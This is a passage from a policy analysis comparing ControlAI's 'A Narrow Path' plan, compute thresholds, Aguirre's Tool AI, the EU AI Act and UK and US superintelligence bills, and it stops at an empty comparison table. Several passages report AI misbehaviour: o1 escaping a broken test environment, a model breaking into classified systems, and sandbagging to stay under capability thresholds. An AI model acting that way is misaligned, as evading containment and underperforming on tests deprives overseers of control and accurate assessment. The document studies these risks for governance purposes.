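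Miotti also uses "superintelligence" more broadly than Bostrom, who meant machines far beyond people in virtually every domain. Miotti means AI that is "smarter than humans across a general range of tasks". A system slightly better than people at most cognitive work could meet that description, and many would call it AGI. The plan's upper limit is therefore close to AGI, although ControlAI seldom uses the term.

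### The four conditions

ControlAI's policy brief *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* describes how a national regulator would enforce the conditions. The regulator could withdraw a developer's licences, delete the developer's systems and pursue criminal charges. The prohibitions would apply even to models too small to need a licence.

| Condition | What it forbids | Main means of enforcement | What the line depends on |
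|---|---|---|---|
| No AIs improving AIs | AI with a major role in developing better AI | A ban, with courts to decide hard cases | What people use the system for |
| No AIs able to break out | AI that can escape the environment its developers set for it | Outside inspectors, with the burden of proof on the developer | The system's abilities compared with the strength of its surroundings |
| No unbounded AIs | AI whose dangerous abilities nobody can rule out or contain | A safety case, meaning a reasoned argument that the system won't use those abilities | What the developer can show |
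| Limited general intelligence | AI that surpasses people at general tasks | Licences that depend on computing power and tests | How capable the system is across many tasks |

### No AIs improving AIs

Miotti considers this ban necessary for any of the other limits to work. Suppose inspectors test a model and find it poor at hacking. If the model can help produce a stronger one within a week, their finding will soon apply to a model nobody uses. He also worries that people couldn't follow improvements that machines made at their own speed.

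"A Narrow Path" proposes banning "found systems" from improving other found systems. ControlAI introduced the term because a ban on all software that helps improve AI would cover even laboratories' text editors. A found system is software, such as a neural network, that programmers find by mathematical optimisation instead of writing it line by line. They can't read a network's weights to learn what it will do. People may still improve AI themselves, and handwritten programs may optimise other handwritten programs. The algorithm that trains a network is also handwritten, so ordinary training seems to be legal.

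Found systems may also give minor help in improving AI. The plan forbids only "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs", according to *Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024). An AI tool may correct a programmer's typos or write trivial functions, but a language model may not train itself by adjusting its own parameters. In the podcast, Miotti describes GPT-4 "considerably" helping to develop GPT-5 as a clear violation. He does not object to a laboratory using AI to transcribe a meeting about its next model. He also exempts chip design, which is surprising because faster chips are one of the main sources of better AI.

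Scientists from several countries, including Turing Award winners, had suggested a similar red line in 2024. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a rule that no AI should be able to improve itself or other AIs "without explicit human approval and assistance". A company might satisfy that rule by having an engineer approve each change an AI proposes. ControlAI's rule forbids the AI from playing a major part in the work even if an engineer approves every change.

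This condition does not depend on how general a system is. It would ban a neural network that could only design other neural networks, even though that network would be as narrow as AlphaGo. It would not ban a general chatbot that plans people's holidays.

### No AIs that can break out

Miotti compares a system that can break out to a prisoner who can open the cell door. His example is o1, which OpenAI was testing on computer-security puzzles in 2024. When one puzzle was broken, the model gained control of the machine hosting it, started a new copy of the environment and solved the puzzle there. It got past one barrier but never left the server. Miotti acknowledges that people dispute whether this was a breakout, and he wants outside inspectors to decide such questions because companies have an interest in the answer.

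A developer that found this ability in a model would have to remove or contain it. If the developer could do neither, the model "shouldn't be around". ControlAI's brief adds that, even with authorisation, a system may not reach outside networks if the regulator considers the degree or scope of its access unsafe.

Whether a system complies depends as much on its surroundings as on the system itself. Stockfish would comply even on an unprotected laptop, because it can only play chess. A skilled hacking agent might not comply in a well-guarded data centre, even if it could do nothing but hack.

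The best general models would now have trouble passing. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, quotes the head of the US National Security Agency as confirming that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Few companies could show that their barriers would contain such a model. The OpenAI agents that got into Hugging Face in July 2026 had already crossed a much bigger boundary than o1 did.

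### No unbounded AIs

Miotti wants AI developers to be able to state, before deployment, what a system will and won't be able to do under given conditions, just as engineers can calculate how much weight a bridge will bear before anyone builds it. Developers can't do this now. They learn what a model can do by testing it after training, and users may still be finding new abilities a year later.

This is fairly easy for some systems. A developer can be confident that a network trained only on cancer scans won't hack anything, because it has learned nothing else and has no means of running code. AlphaFold is much more powerful, but it produces only protein structures. Miotti calls the assurance for AlphaFold "a very confident estimate" and doesn't demand certainty.

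Miotti disagreed when the podcast's host suggested that "unbounded" is another word for "general", although these examples make it sound that way. He thinks it is possible in principle to bound a general system, although nobody has done it. The developer would only have to rule out specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, not list everything the system can do. One way would be to show that the training data contained no chemistry and that the model had not inferred any from anything else.

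Keeping a model from learning chemistry would be difficult because the subject appears in writing about cookery, medicine and farming, and in crime fiction. A developer would have to find and remove it from an enormous body of text. If the model also had a browser, it could look up the chemistry it had not learned.

Being narrow doesn't guarantee that a system's dangerous capabilities are bounded, either. Miotti himself warns that a more powerful AlphaFold covering most of chemistry and biology could help someone create new pathogens. Its developer could easily show that it will never write a computer virus, but would find it much harder to show that it can't design a pathogen, because that task falls within the system's speciality.

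### A limit on general intelligence

The remaining condition would keep AI from reaching a superhuman level at general tasks. Ideally, Miotti says, a regulator would measure a system's intelligence, find the level at which AI could overpower people, and set a limit below it with a safety margin, as engineers do. But no such measure exists. He compares this to the study of heat before thermometers, when people put one hand in cold water and the other in hot and wrote down how different the two felt.

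Until there is a better measure, ControlAI would use substitutes. Its brief sets out three licences:

| Licence | Who needs one | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers of models that take more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train | A plan for reducing risks, including how to shut the system down |
| Compute | Data centres and cloud companies with more than 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second | Tracking hardware and knowing who the customers are |
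| Application | Developers who build on a licensed model | Approval, which is automatic unless the model's abilities increase significantly |

The application licence covers the fact that a developer can make a model much more capable by giving it tools, a case that a limit on training alone would miss.

Together, the two numbers mean that a company couldn't quickly train a model that needs a licence in a data centre that doesn't. A data centre running at 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second would need 10<sup>8</sup> seconds, or just over three years, to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations. About a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, a standard choice for AI companies in 2024, can run at that speed. Miotti also wants a cap on the capacity of even the largest data centres, so that inspectors would know how long a rule-breaker would need to train a forbidden model. He borrows the idea from nuclear arms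 control, where "breakout time" is how long a country would need to make enough material for a bomb.

Supervision starts at these thresholds. A model above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would be legal if it had a licence and met the other conditions. The largest training runs of 2025 probably used ten times that much, so the leading models of 2026 would need licences.

Compute is a poor measure of a model's capability if the model gets more out of each operation. As a backstop, Miotti proposes testing AI against remote workers on the tasks they do. A system that outperformed them would count as having crossed the compute threshold, however little compute had gone into it. He prefers this to exam-style benchmarks, which developers can train their models to beat, and would ask whether a model could do 80% or 90% of a salesperson's work.

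ControlAI has not always been so careful about evidence of this kind. A reader who checked the sources in the introduction to *A Narrow Path* found that it supported a claim about AI rivalling humanity with an article about giving ChatGPT an IQ test. The reader thought the claim was probably true but that the article didn't establish it.

The remote-worker test is more relevant to jobs than an IQ score is, but the regulator must still make the same choices as with any other measure of generality, including which tasks to test. Transcribers and tax lawyers both work remotely, and AI might beat one long before the other. Today's models might fall below the line if the regulator chose jobs like those at Epoch AI, where leading models fell short of the standard for an employee, but might not if it chose simpler jobs.

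### What specialised AI would still deliver

Miotti says ControlAI does not want to stop AI in general. He told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that even without superintelligence, most labour would be automated at the current rate, and work and education would look completely different within five to ten years. His examples of permitted AI are mainly scientific and medical, such as cancer scanners and protein models. He also hopes for a system like AlphaFold that would prove statements about software, so that engineers could check that a program can't misbehave.

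Miotti's largest hopes for the plan, ending disease and extreme poverty, depend on the transformative AI of Phase 2 as well as specialised AI. He still expects the results to resemble AlphaFold "in many ways", since a society could benefit from a very powerful chemistry tool without giving it goals of its own.

The forecast about labour is in tension with the remote-worker test. If AI takes over most office work, some system may have to outperform remote workers, which would trigger the licensing rules. Thousands of specialised systems, each doing a single job, could avoid this. But as Drexler's proposal for AI services shows, such a collection could amount to AGI even if no single system did, and an inspector who tested each system separately would find none that exceeded the threshold.

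Miotti also mentions AlphaProof as progress towards automatic proof, but general models have since overtaken it. His examples from 2024 therefore understate what would be lost under the plan now.

ControlAI's campaign draws a simpler contrast than the plan does. By 5 May 2026, 125 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies had signed its statement, according to lgonza, who belongs to a group that works with ControlAI. The statement praises "specialised AIs", such as those advancing science and medicine, and warns that superintelligent ones would endanger national and global security. It calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems but doesn't mention general-purpose AI, which the four conditions would affect most.

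### Three systems under the conditions

The conditions are easier to compare when applied to particular systems. No regulator has applied ControlAI's definitions, so the verdicts below are inferences from those definitions.

| Condition | Protein-structure predictor | General chatbot | Coding agent used in AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AIs improving AIs | Passes | Passes, if nobody uses it to develop better AI | Fails if its role is major |
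| No AIs able to break out | Passes | Depends on its tools and abilities | Doubtful |
| No unbounded AIs | Probably passes | Fails on a strict reading | Fails on a strict reading |
| Limited general intelligence | Passes | Probably needs a licence, and may face a limit | Probably needs a licence, and may face a limit |

The protein-structure predictor is a found system, but it works on molecules, not on other AI. It returns a structure and then stops, so it has no obvious way to escape. Training one takes far less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The only real concern is whether its predictions could help someone make a weapon, which the regulator would want to know before release.

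The hardest requirement for a chatbot to meet is ruling out dangerous abilities in advance. If nobody has bounded a general system, no current chatbot meets that condition as Miotti describes it. He doesn't seem to want to ban chatbots, and says he is usually happy with ChatGPT's answers. A lenient regulator might accept tests showing that the model refuses to help with weapons, though that would be weaker evidence than his bridge builders have. A strict regulator could take every major chatbot off the market without ruling that any of them was too general.

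Much depends on how the coding agent is used. If a bank and an AI laboratory ran identical copies, the bank's might maintain payment software while the laboratory's wrote training code, ran experiments and suggested what to try next. Only the laboratory's copy would break the rule against AIs improving AIs. Both would still have to satisfy the other conditions, and both would have difficulty meeting the rule on breaking out, because an agent that can install programs, use a network and fix whatever goes wrong has most of what it needs to leave its environment.

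### Major help, minor help and "found systems"

*Critique of The Narrow Path* accepts that the limits on breaking out and on unbounded AI are reasonable, and possibly the limit on general intelligence too, but it objects to the ban on AIs improving AIs. It argues that the boundary between major and minor help will be either too strict to put into practice or too weak to be useful. A short program that searches for good training settings might look trivial to a programmer and serious to a regulator. Programmers also let AI draft code that they could have written themselves, then edit it. The AI then mainly saves time, and it is unclear how much time it must save before its role counts as major.

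The problem has grown since 2024. At Google DeepMind, AI now writes most of the production code, but people still steer or contribute to most of the changes. AI's role would be major if a court counted lines of code, but might still be minor if the court considered who was directing the work.

Miotti replies that the cases lie on a spectrum and that courts are there to settle the difficult ones. Laws do rely on words like "reasonable" and "substantial", and a regulator could clarify this rule by publishing lists of permitted uses. But courts can take years to decide a case, and ControlAI fears that AI could improve itself much faster than that. The reply is more convincing for companies that want to obey the rule than for those that want to test its limits.

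The critique recommends dropping this ban and building a less demanding plan around control evaluations, which test whether a developer's safeguards would hold even against a model that was trying to get around them. The evidence is still mixed on how much AI's help with research speeds up progress. If it makes little difference, the critique's plan would be better. If it sets off rapid improvement, Miotti is right that rules written for today's models would soon be useless.

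ControlAI gave a different answer in the discussion that followed its announcement of *A Narrow Path*. When a critic called the ban too onerous, it replied that the definition of "found systems" limits the rule to a very small subset of AI activity. In the last message of the exchange, another reader asked whether the definition would include ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system, since their weights come from mathematical optimisation.

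The reader is right that the definition of a found system covers AlphaFold and every other modern neural network. ControlAI's answer still has some merit, because the rule doesn't forbid found systems themselves. It applies only when a found system helps improve another, and the vast majority of people who use ChatGPT never use it for that.

For AI companies, however, the definition exempts very little, and it may cover more than ControlAI intended. Developers often train a model by having a second one grade its replies, or by having it imitate a stronger model's solutions. In both cases, one found system contributes substantially to improving another. If that counts as a major role, the rule would affect how companies train ordinary chatbots as well as futuristic research agents. ControlAI would need to say whether it does, because "found" describes only where a system came from, not how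 much it contributes.

### Algorithms that need less computing power

Another reader of the announcement thought the plan's main weakness was that regulators can't easily stop better algorithms by watching large data centres. Suppose better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After three years, a result that once took 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would take a twenty-seventh of that. A data centre too small to need a licence could then produce it in about six weeks instead of three years.

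A company could also split a training run across many small data centres. A hundred of them could together perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations in under 12 days if linking them didn't slow the training. Miotti points out that it would slow it a lot, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and the internet is slow compared with the connections inside one building. He would rely on inspections and sanctions against anyone who tried this.

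In the podcast, Miotti said that models that gain ability by doing more computation while in use pose a challenge to compute limits but don't make them worthless. He wants several kinds of rule because any one of them may fail. The remote-worker test would catch an efficient model that fell below the compute threshold, and the ban on AIs improving AIs would slow the search for better algorithms.

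These replies help more with companies that submit to testing than with secret projects, because inspectors can't compare a model with remote workers if they don't know the model exists. The plan also lets people keep improving algorithms by themselves and lets AI keep designing better chips. Scher (2025), writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes an international agreement that would restrict dangerous AI research as well as large training runs. This would address the problem more directly, but governments would have to police ideas, which are much easier to hide than data centres.

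By June 2026 Miotti had largely accepted the point. He wrote that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips might within a few years make the resources needed for superintelligence too small to monitor. He takes this as a reason to agree on a ban quickly, and hopes governments can act while training still needs buildings visible from space. It also means the plan's thresholds might not last its intended 20 years unless regulators kept lowering them. Lower thresholds would cover more and more harmless systems.

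### The 2025 red-teaming

In June 2025, Apart Research held a short research competition to find weaknesses in the plan. Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* includes the summary of an entry by Gideon Daniel Giftson T, who reviewed six of the plan's policies. He found some definitions vague, thought the policies on AI capabilities lacked a sound technical basis, and considered the licensing scheme inequitable. He also saw too little planning for unlikely disasters and too few incentives for countries to sign the treaty.

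A reviewer agreed about the incentives, at least in Phase 0, and raised the problem of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. This is a serious problem for the remote-worker comparison, because it is much harder to prove by testing that a system lacks an ability than that it has one. A model that could tell it was being tested, or a company that wanted to avoid a licence, could keep the score just below the threshold.

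ControlAI offers countries that join a share in what GUARD develops, but GUARD would not be set up until Phase 1. A country that depends on foreign chips might join earlier to protect its supply, while one that makes its own would have less to lose by staying out.

Giftson's remedies include oversight starting with chip manufacturing, and a moratorium on developing general AI until researchers have better tools for analysing it. He doesn't claim they would guarantee 20 years without superintelligence. The moratorium would also make the plan depend much more on the distinction between narrow and general AI. Regulators would have to decide whether a translator with broad knowledge, or an agent that can write any kind of software, counts as general. ControlAI's version lets them ask what the agent is working on and whether anyone can contain it.

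### Does the plan need a sharp line between narrow AI and AGI?

A regulator could apply three of the conditions in "A Narrow Path" without taking a view on what AGI is. It would enforce the limit on general intelligence with numbers and comparisons that work even if generality is a matter of degree, so gradual progress is not an objection to a plan like this.

Several of the other lines the plan needs are vague. "Major role", "unsafe" access and a convincing safety case all have borderline cases. Still, an inspector can look for evidence about each in a company's code records, network permissions and test results. These records would not settle whether a model is an AGI, because people disagree about what counts as one.

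The plan relies on the distinction when it promises that people can give up superintelligence and keep most of the benefits of AI. This promise is most plausible if valuable work comes from systems like AlphaFold, which pass all four conditions fairly easily. The more that work comes from general models, the more the plan depends on somebody learning how to bound them. Miotti thinks researchers can do that with a better understanding of how such models work, but he expects the science of intelligence to be a major undertaking. If that science took 15 of the 20 years to develop, a strict regulator would have to keep many useful systems off the market until then.

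ControlAI now campaigns mainly for a treaty against superintelligence, and it has drafted a bill for the UK. A ban with a single target is easier to explain to a politician than the four conditions and three licences in "A Narrow Path". But governments couldn't safely wait until a system was finished to decide whether the ban applied, so they would still need earlier warning signs, such as AI doing much of the work of building its successor.

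## Can a law or treaty state where the line is?

ControlAI's plan leaves its vaguest terms, such as "major role", for a regulator or a court to settle. A law or treaty needs more exact wording, because people could go to prison for crossing the line. Legislators and campaigners have tried defining the line by how broad a system is, how much computing power it takes, which traits it combines, and how much damage it could do.

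### Breadth: the EU's "significant generality"

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025. A model counts as general-purpose if it "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. "Significant" and "wide" are vague, so the European Commission published guidelines in July 2025 with a rough test. Under the guidelines, a model is normally general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and it can generate language, or can turn text into images or video.

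The test has two parts because a compute threshold alone would include large specialised systems. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, probably took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train, but it produces only moves. The Commission also lets evidence about a model's abilities override the test. Its examples of large but narrow models include ones that only transcribe speech, play chess or model the weather. A large transcription model passes both parts of the test, since it outputs language, but it is not general-purpose because it does only one job.

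This threshold is far too low to separate narrow AI from AGI. According to the Commission, 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP is roughly what developers use to train a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data. Training takes about six operations per weight for each fragment of text, so that much computation covers some 17 trillion fragments. Such a model could run on a phone and would do poorly at most of the tasks it attempted. The EU can reasonably include it because the basic duties, such as documenting the model and summarising its training data, are light. Heavier duties, including safety evaluations, apply to models that pose "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP does so.

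The definition misses dangerous narrow systems, such as a protein-design model that could design toxic proteins. It would also miss a collection of specialised services like the one Drexler described, if each service ran on its own narrow model. And it excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, a stage that may last months for a laboratory's most capable model.

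### Compute: caps from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP

A number is easier to enforce than a word like "significant", but people disagree widely about which number to choose.

| Training compute | What happens at this level |
|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Monitoring starts under a 2025 draft treaty |
| 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | The EU normally treats a language model as general-purpose |
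| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | The draft treaty's ban starts |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | The EU presumes systemic risk, and "A Narrow Path" would require a licence |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | The largest training runs probably reached this level in 2025 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | Anthony Aguirre's proposed cap |

Aguirre would prohibit training a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP or running one at more than 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second. A data centre working at the speed cap would reach the training cap in about 116 days. A hundred thousand H100 chips can run at roughly that speed. Jensen Huang said that GPT-6 Astra trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's newer and faster chips, so the leading models may already be close to Aguirre's training cap or past it.

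The cap on running a model would still allow a system that could replace the office workers of a large country, if every copy of the model could do an office worker's job. A model with 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion operations to produce each fragment of text. At the cap of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second and perfect efficiency, it could produce 500 million fragments a second, enough for 50 million copies each writing ten fragments a second.

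The draft treaty is much stricter. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Companies could keep using their existing models, so the treaty would freeze AI near its present level instead of removing it. Inspectors would find and track AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. At full speed, 16 such chips would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in about two years.

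These thresholds would cover some narrow AI. AlphaGo Zero would have needed approval. ESM3, a protein model from 2024, took slightly more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train and would have been illegal without an exemption. The treaty plans exceptions for "safe, narrow AI activities", such as self-driving cars, but officials would then have to decide which activities are narrow. A numerical threshold was attractive because it avoided that decision.

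A fixed cap also weakens as algorithms get more out of each operation, just as the thresholds in "A Narrow Path" would. If efficiency triples every year, after *t* years a cap of C permits a model that would have taken C × 3<sup>*t*</sup> when the cap was set. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP today, the most Aguirre would allow, would fit under the treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> in a little over six years.

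Regulators could respond by cutting the cap each year to a third of its previous level. Over the same six years, the threshold for the treaty's ban would fall from 10<sup>24</sup> to about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in less than a day. The ban would then apply to anyone with half a million dollars' worth of chips, and inspectors could no longer enforce it by watching large data centres.

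Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well. Medium-sized training runs would be allowed only with approved methods, and an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research. They think governments could enforce this because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them and protect whistleblowers. That seems possible for leading laboratories but much harder for a mathematician working alone. The exceptions for narrow AI could also let general methods through. The transformer was developed for translation, which an official might well have approved as safe and narrow.

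They acknowledge that their proposal would be enough only if governments adopted it soon, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

### Three traits at once: Aguirre's "Tool AI"

Besides compute, Aguirre considers a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence, by which he means roughly what Morris and colleagues call performance. He locates the danger in systems that are high in all three. He uses "Tool AI" for systems that people can control and that are not high in all three. His safety requirements increase with the number of traits in which a system is strong, and his compute caps add an outright ban.

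Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* gives examples of systems with one strong trait. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo is highly capable. Aguirre considers these the least worrying. Systems with two strong traits are more useful and riskier, and he would allow them under careful management. One example is a "passive oracle", a highly capable general system that only answers questions.

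Society would give up much less under this rule than under one that allowed only narrow AI. The best AI mathematicians are now general models, and people could keep using them to find proofs as long as the models had little autonomy. Aguirre accepts that society would still lose some benefits, including faster cures for some diseases. He argues that society can always build AGI later if it turns out to be safe, but can't undo it if it goes wrong.

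A rule that requires all three traits can give odd results near the boundary. Suppose inspectors score each trait out of ten and count seven or more as strong. A system that scores 7, 7 and 7 crosses the line, while one that scores 10, 10 and 6 counts as a tool, though the second may be more dangerous. Aguirre partly allows for this by urging "enormous care" with systems close to the threshold. The rule would also cover a capable general agent that poses little danger, for example one that can't spend more than £50 without permission.

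Its biggest weakness is that autonomy is easy to add. Suppose a company sells an oracle, and a customer writes a short program that asks it, "What should I do next to reach this goal?" The program carries out the answer, reports the result and asks again. The customer now has an agent, although the company sold only a tool. A law based on the three traits would have to control what customers do with a model, or judge the model by what it could become with a little software.

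Aguirre also allows composite systems, in which no component comes near AGI but the whole is very general and very capable. Drexler's services could qualify. Aguirre accepts such a system only if people strictly control it. They must make the important decisions themselves, and wherever the system acts alone, its makers must give a numerical probability of failure and justify it. Engineers do this for aircraft, but nobody can yet do it for a large language model. Aguirre hopes that mathematical proofs about software will eventually make it possible.

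Aguirre asks whether Tool AI would be manageable and answers "a clear...maybe". He worries that AI could replace the team of chemists that somebody who wants chemical weapons has to hire today, and he expects Tool AI to displace many workers. His optimism depended on tools staying about as powerful as the best systems of 2025, when he was writing, and the best systems are now considerably more powerful.

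### Danger: the UK bill

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted, in the UK Parliament. ControlAI's May draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities: the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes the same definition from the bill Sobel introduced. The bill takes no account of how many tasks a system can do.

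The approach follows from Sobel's view, which he gave in PoliticsHome, that superintelligence is "a threat actor in its own right", not a weapon that a country could possess. ControlAI had already tried a similar definition in an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. Its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* covered AI that could "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system had to be capable of all three, so the later definition is easier to meet.

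Defining superintelligence by the danger it poses handles some cases that the other definitions cannot. A system that could only hack would count as superintelligence if it could disable the police and the army, while a chatbot that plans holidays would not, however many other harmless things it could do. But the definition excludes AI that could do nearly every office job without threatening the authorities, so it would not help people who oppose AGI because of unemployment.

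The definition also depends on how well the authorities protect themselves. The same model could count as superintelligence in a country with weak computer security but not in one with strong security. If Anthropic's Mythos could break into most of the US National Security Agency's classified systems, a British prosecutor might argue that it already qualifies as superintelligence.

Nobody can safely test whether a system is able to defeat an army, so the draft also regulates warning signs, which it calls precursors.

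| Kind of precursor | What it covers | What the draft would do |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power for AI, and anything ministers add | Make large suppliers record who uses it |
| Skills | Hacking, harmful manipulation of people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons, all without meaningful human direction | Require developers to take precautions against improving them |
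| Accelerants | Automated AI research | Ban it |

The precursor skills could cover a good deal of narrow AI. The financial one applies to AI that can independently control financial assets on a scale that would let it buy services or hire people, and a good automatic trading program might meet that description. The draft treats work designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill as helping to develop superintelligence, an offence with a maximum sentence of life in prison. Read literally, this could make a programmer at an investment fund a criminal. A court would probably try to avoid that result, perhaps by pointing out that a precursor skill is supposed to indicate that a system is close to superintelligence. Individuals would also have a defence if they could not reasonably have known what they were contributing to and had taken all reasonable steps to avoid it.

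Developers would have to take precautions even with abilities that tend to transfer to the listed skills. Programming is a likely example, since a model that is good at finding faults in software is usually good at exploiting them. The precautions could therefore affect almost every leading model.

The term "material improvement" also raises the paradox of the heap again. The draft counts an improvement as material if an expert would call it a meaningful increase in the system's capacity, but it sets no baseline for the comparison. A company that released a slightly better hacking model every week could say that no single update was material. Parliament could prevent this by specifying a baseline, such as the model's ability on the day the law took effect.

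"A Narrow Path" would bar AI from playing a major role in AI research, even if an engineer approves every change. The draft bill would let AI choose research methods as long as a person has approved them before each material stage. That makes the bill easier for companies to obey, but also easier to satisfy with a signature from someone who hasn't understood the proposal. The bill is stricter about hardware, because its ban on automated research covers designing AI chips, which Miotti had been willing to exempt.

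The bill is unlikely to become law. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law, and Pinsent Masons notes that bills from individual members rarely pass. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. The government refused. Parliament scheduled the second reading, the first full debate, for 13 November. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers were exploring narrower measures against national security risks.

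### Breadth and danger together: the US bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress on 23 September 2026. Under their bill, a system is superintelligence if it is both broad and capable enough, or if it is dangerous enough. The bill would pause work on systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

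Sanders and Casar published a summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* three weeks before they introduced the bill. The summary defined superintelligence as AI with capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The definition also included AI that someone could easily modify to reach that level, which covers the case of the customer who turns an oracle into an agent.

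Today's best models probably meet that definition. They pass professional exams in law and medicine, write software, and solve mathematics problems that almost no one else can. GPT-6 Astra also learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the typical human player. These tasks are a broad range by any ordinary meaning of the words. The model is weak at others, such as learning a job over several months, but the definition doesn't require it to match people at *most* tasks. A system could therefore be superintelligence without being AGI, which is strange because superintelligence usually means AI far beyond the best humans at nearly everything.

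The summary doesn't specify which humans are the standard. If "human" meant the best human in each field, the verdict would change. Few models could match leading trial lawyers or novelists, and today's models would probably fail across any range of tasks that included many such fields.

The bill appears to set a higher bar. Stan describes its first definition as covering a system that "beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks", and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also refers to AI that exceeds human cognition. A system that only matched people, or exceeded them at only a large minority of tasks, would not qualify. Whether today's models qualify depends on the list of tasks and the people in the comparison, as it does with the grid of levels. That uncertainty is more serious in a criminal law than in a research paper, because American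 courts can strike down a criminal statute if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, and this bill carries up to 20 years in prison.

The other definition covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' summary lists "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as one way to do this. "Overthrowing" is fairly clear, but "undermining" could include spreading false stories during an election, which existing models can do.

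Most of the bill's immediate effect would come from its list of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning traits that could lead to superintelligence. They include the capacity to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions.

In November, Del Schlangen argued in the libertarian magazine Reason that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displayed even one of the traits, and its sponsors had said in a press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen also objected that the bill would punish recklessness as well as intent, and that it targets what systems could do rather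 than harm they have done.

The evidence on AI research mostly supports him. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI was completing 26% of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which requires progress at twice the fastest earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks the company has already crossed it. Google DeepMind, however, reported no significant speed-up with its own models. A defence lawyer could argue that automating a quarter of the work is not automating the process, but if the rate of progress had doubled, it would still be hard to argue that "greatly accelerate" did not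 apply.

The traits would also apply to narrow systems. A poker program that bluffs has some capacity to deceive humans, and a specialised protein designer might help someone develop a biological weapon. Neither is on the way to superintelligence. If the department applied the list literally, it would have to ban the poker program but allow a far more general system that had none of the six traits.

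The sponsors have given a partial answer. When they introduced the bill, Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs, Roll Call reports. Sanders said it would be irresponsible to let companies make their products "even more advanced" if their leaders admit they are losing control. These remarks suggest that they want to stop only the leading laboratories, so they might not regard part of Schlangen's charge as a criticism. But a ban on possessing current models goes much further than a pause, which would let companies keep selling them. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement. It would avoid the problem of the poker player, but it would still need to define that term, which the current bill does not.

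Other critics object to the aim as well as the wording. Daniel Castro, president of the technology think tank ITIF (2026), called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would delay medical and scientific progress and keep costs high for families. The Alliance for Secure AI, which shares the sponsors' concern about superintelligence, still wanted "a more measured approach".

The bill has not become law and has little chance in this Congress. Republicans hold the majority, and President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Unfinished bills lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

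### Five systems under the five texts

The four proposals place the same systems on different sides of the line. No court or inspector has applied any of them, so the entries below are inferences from the proposals' wording. Aguirre's column covers his three traits but not his compute caps.

| System | EU AI Act | Draft treaty | Aguirre's three traits | UK draft bill | US bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
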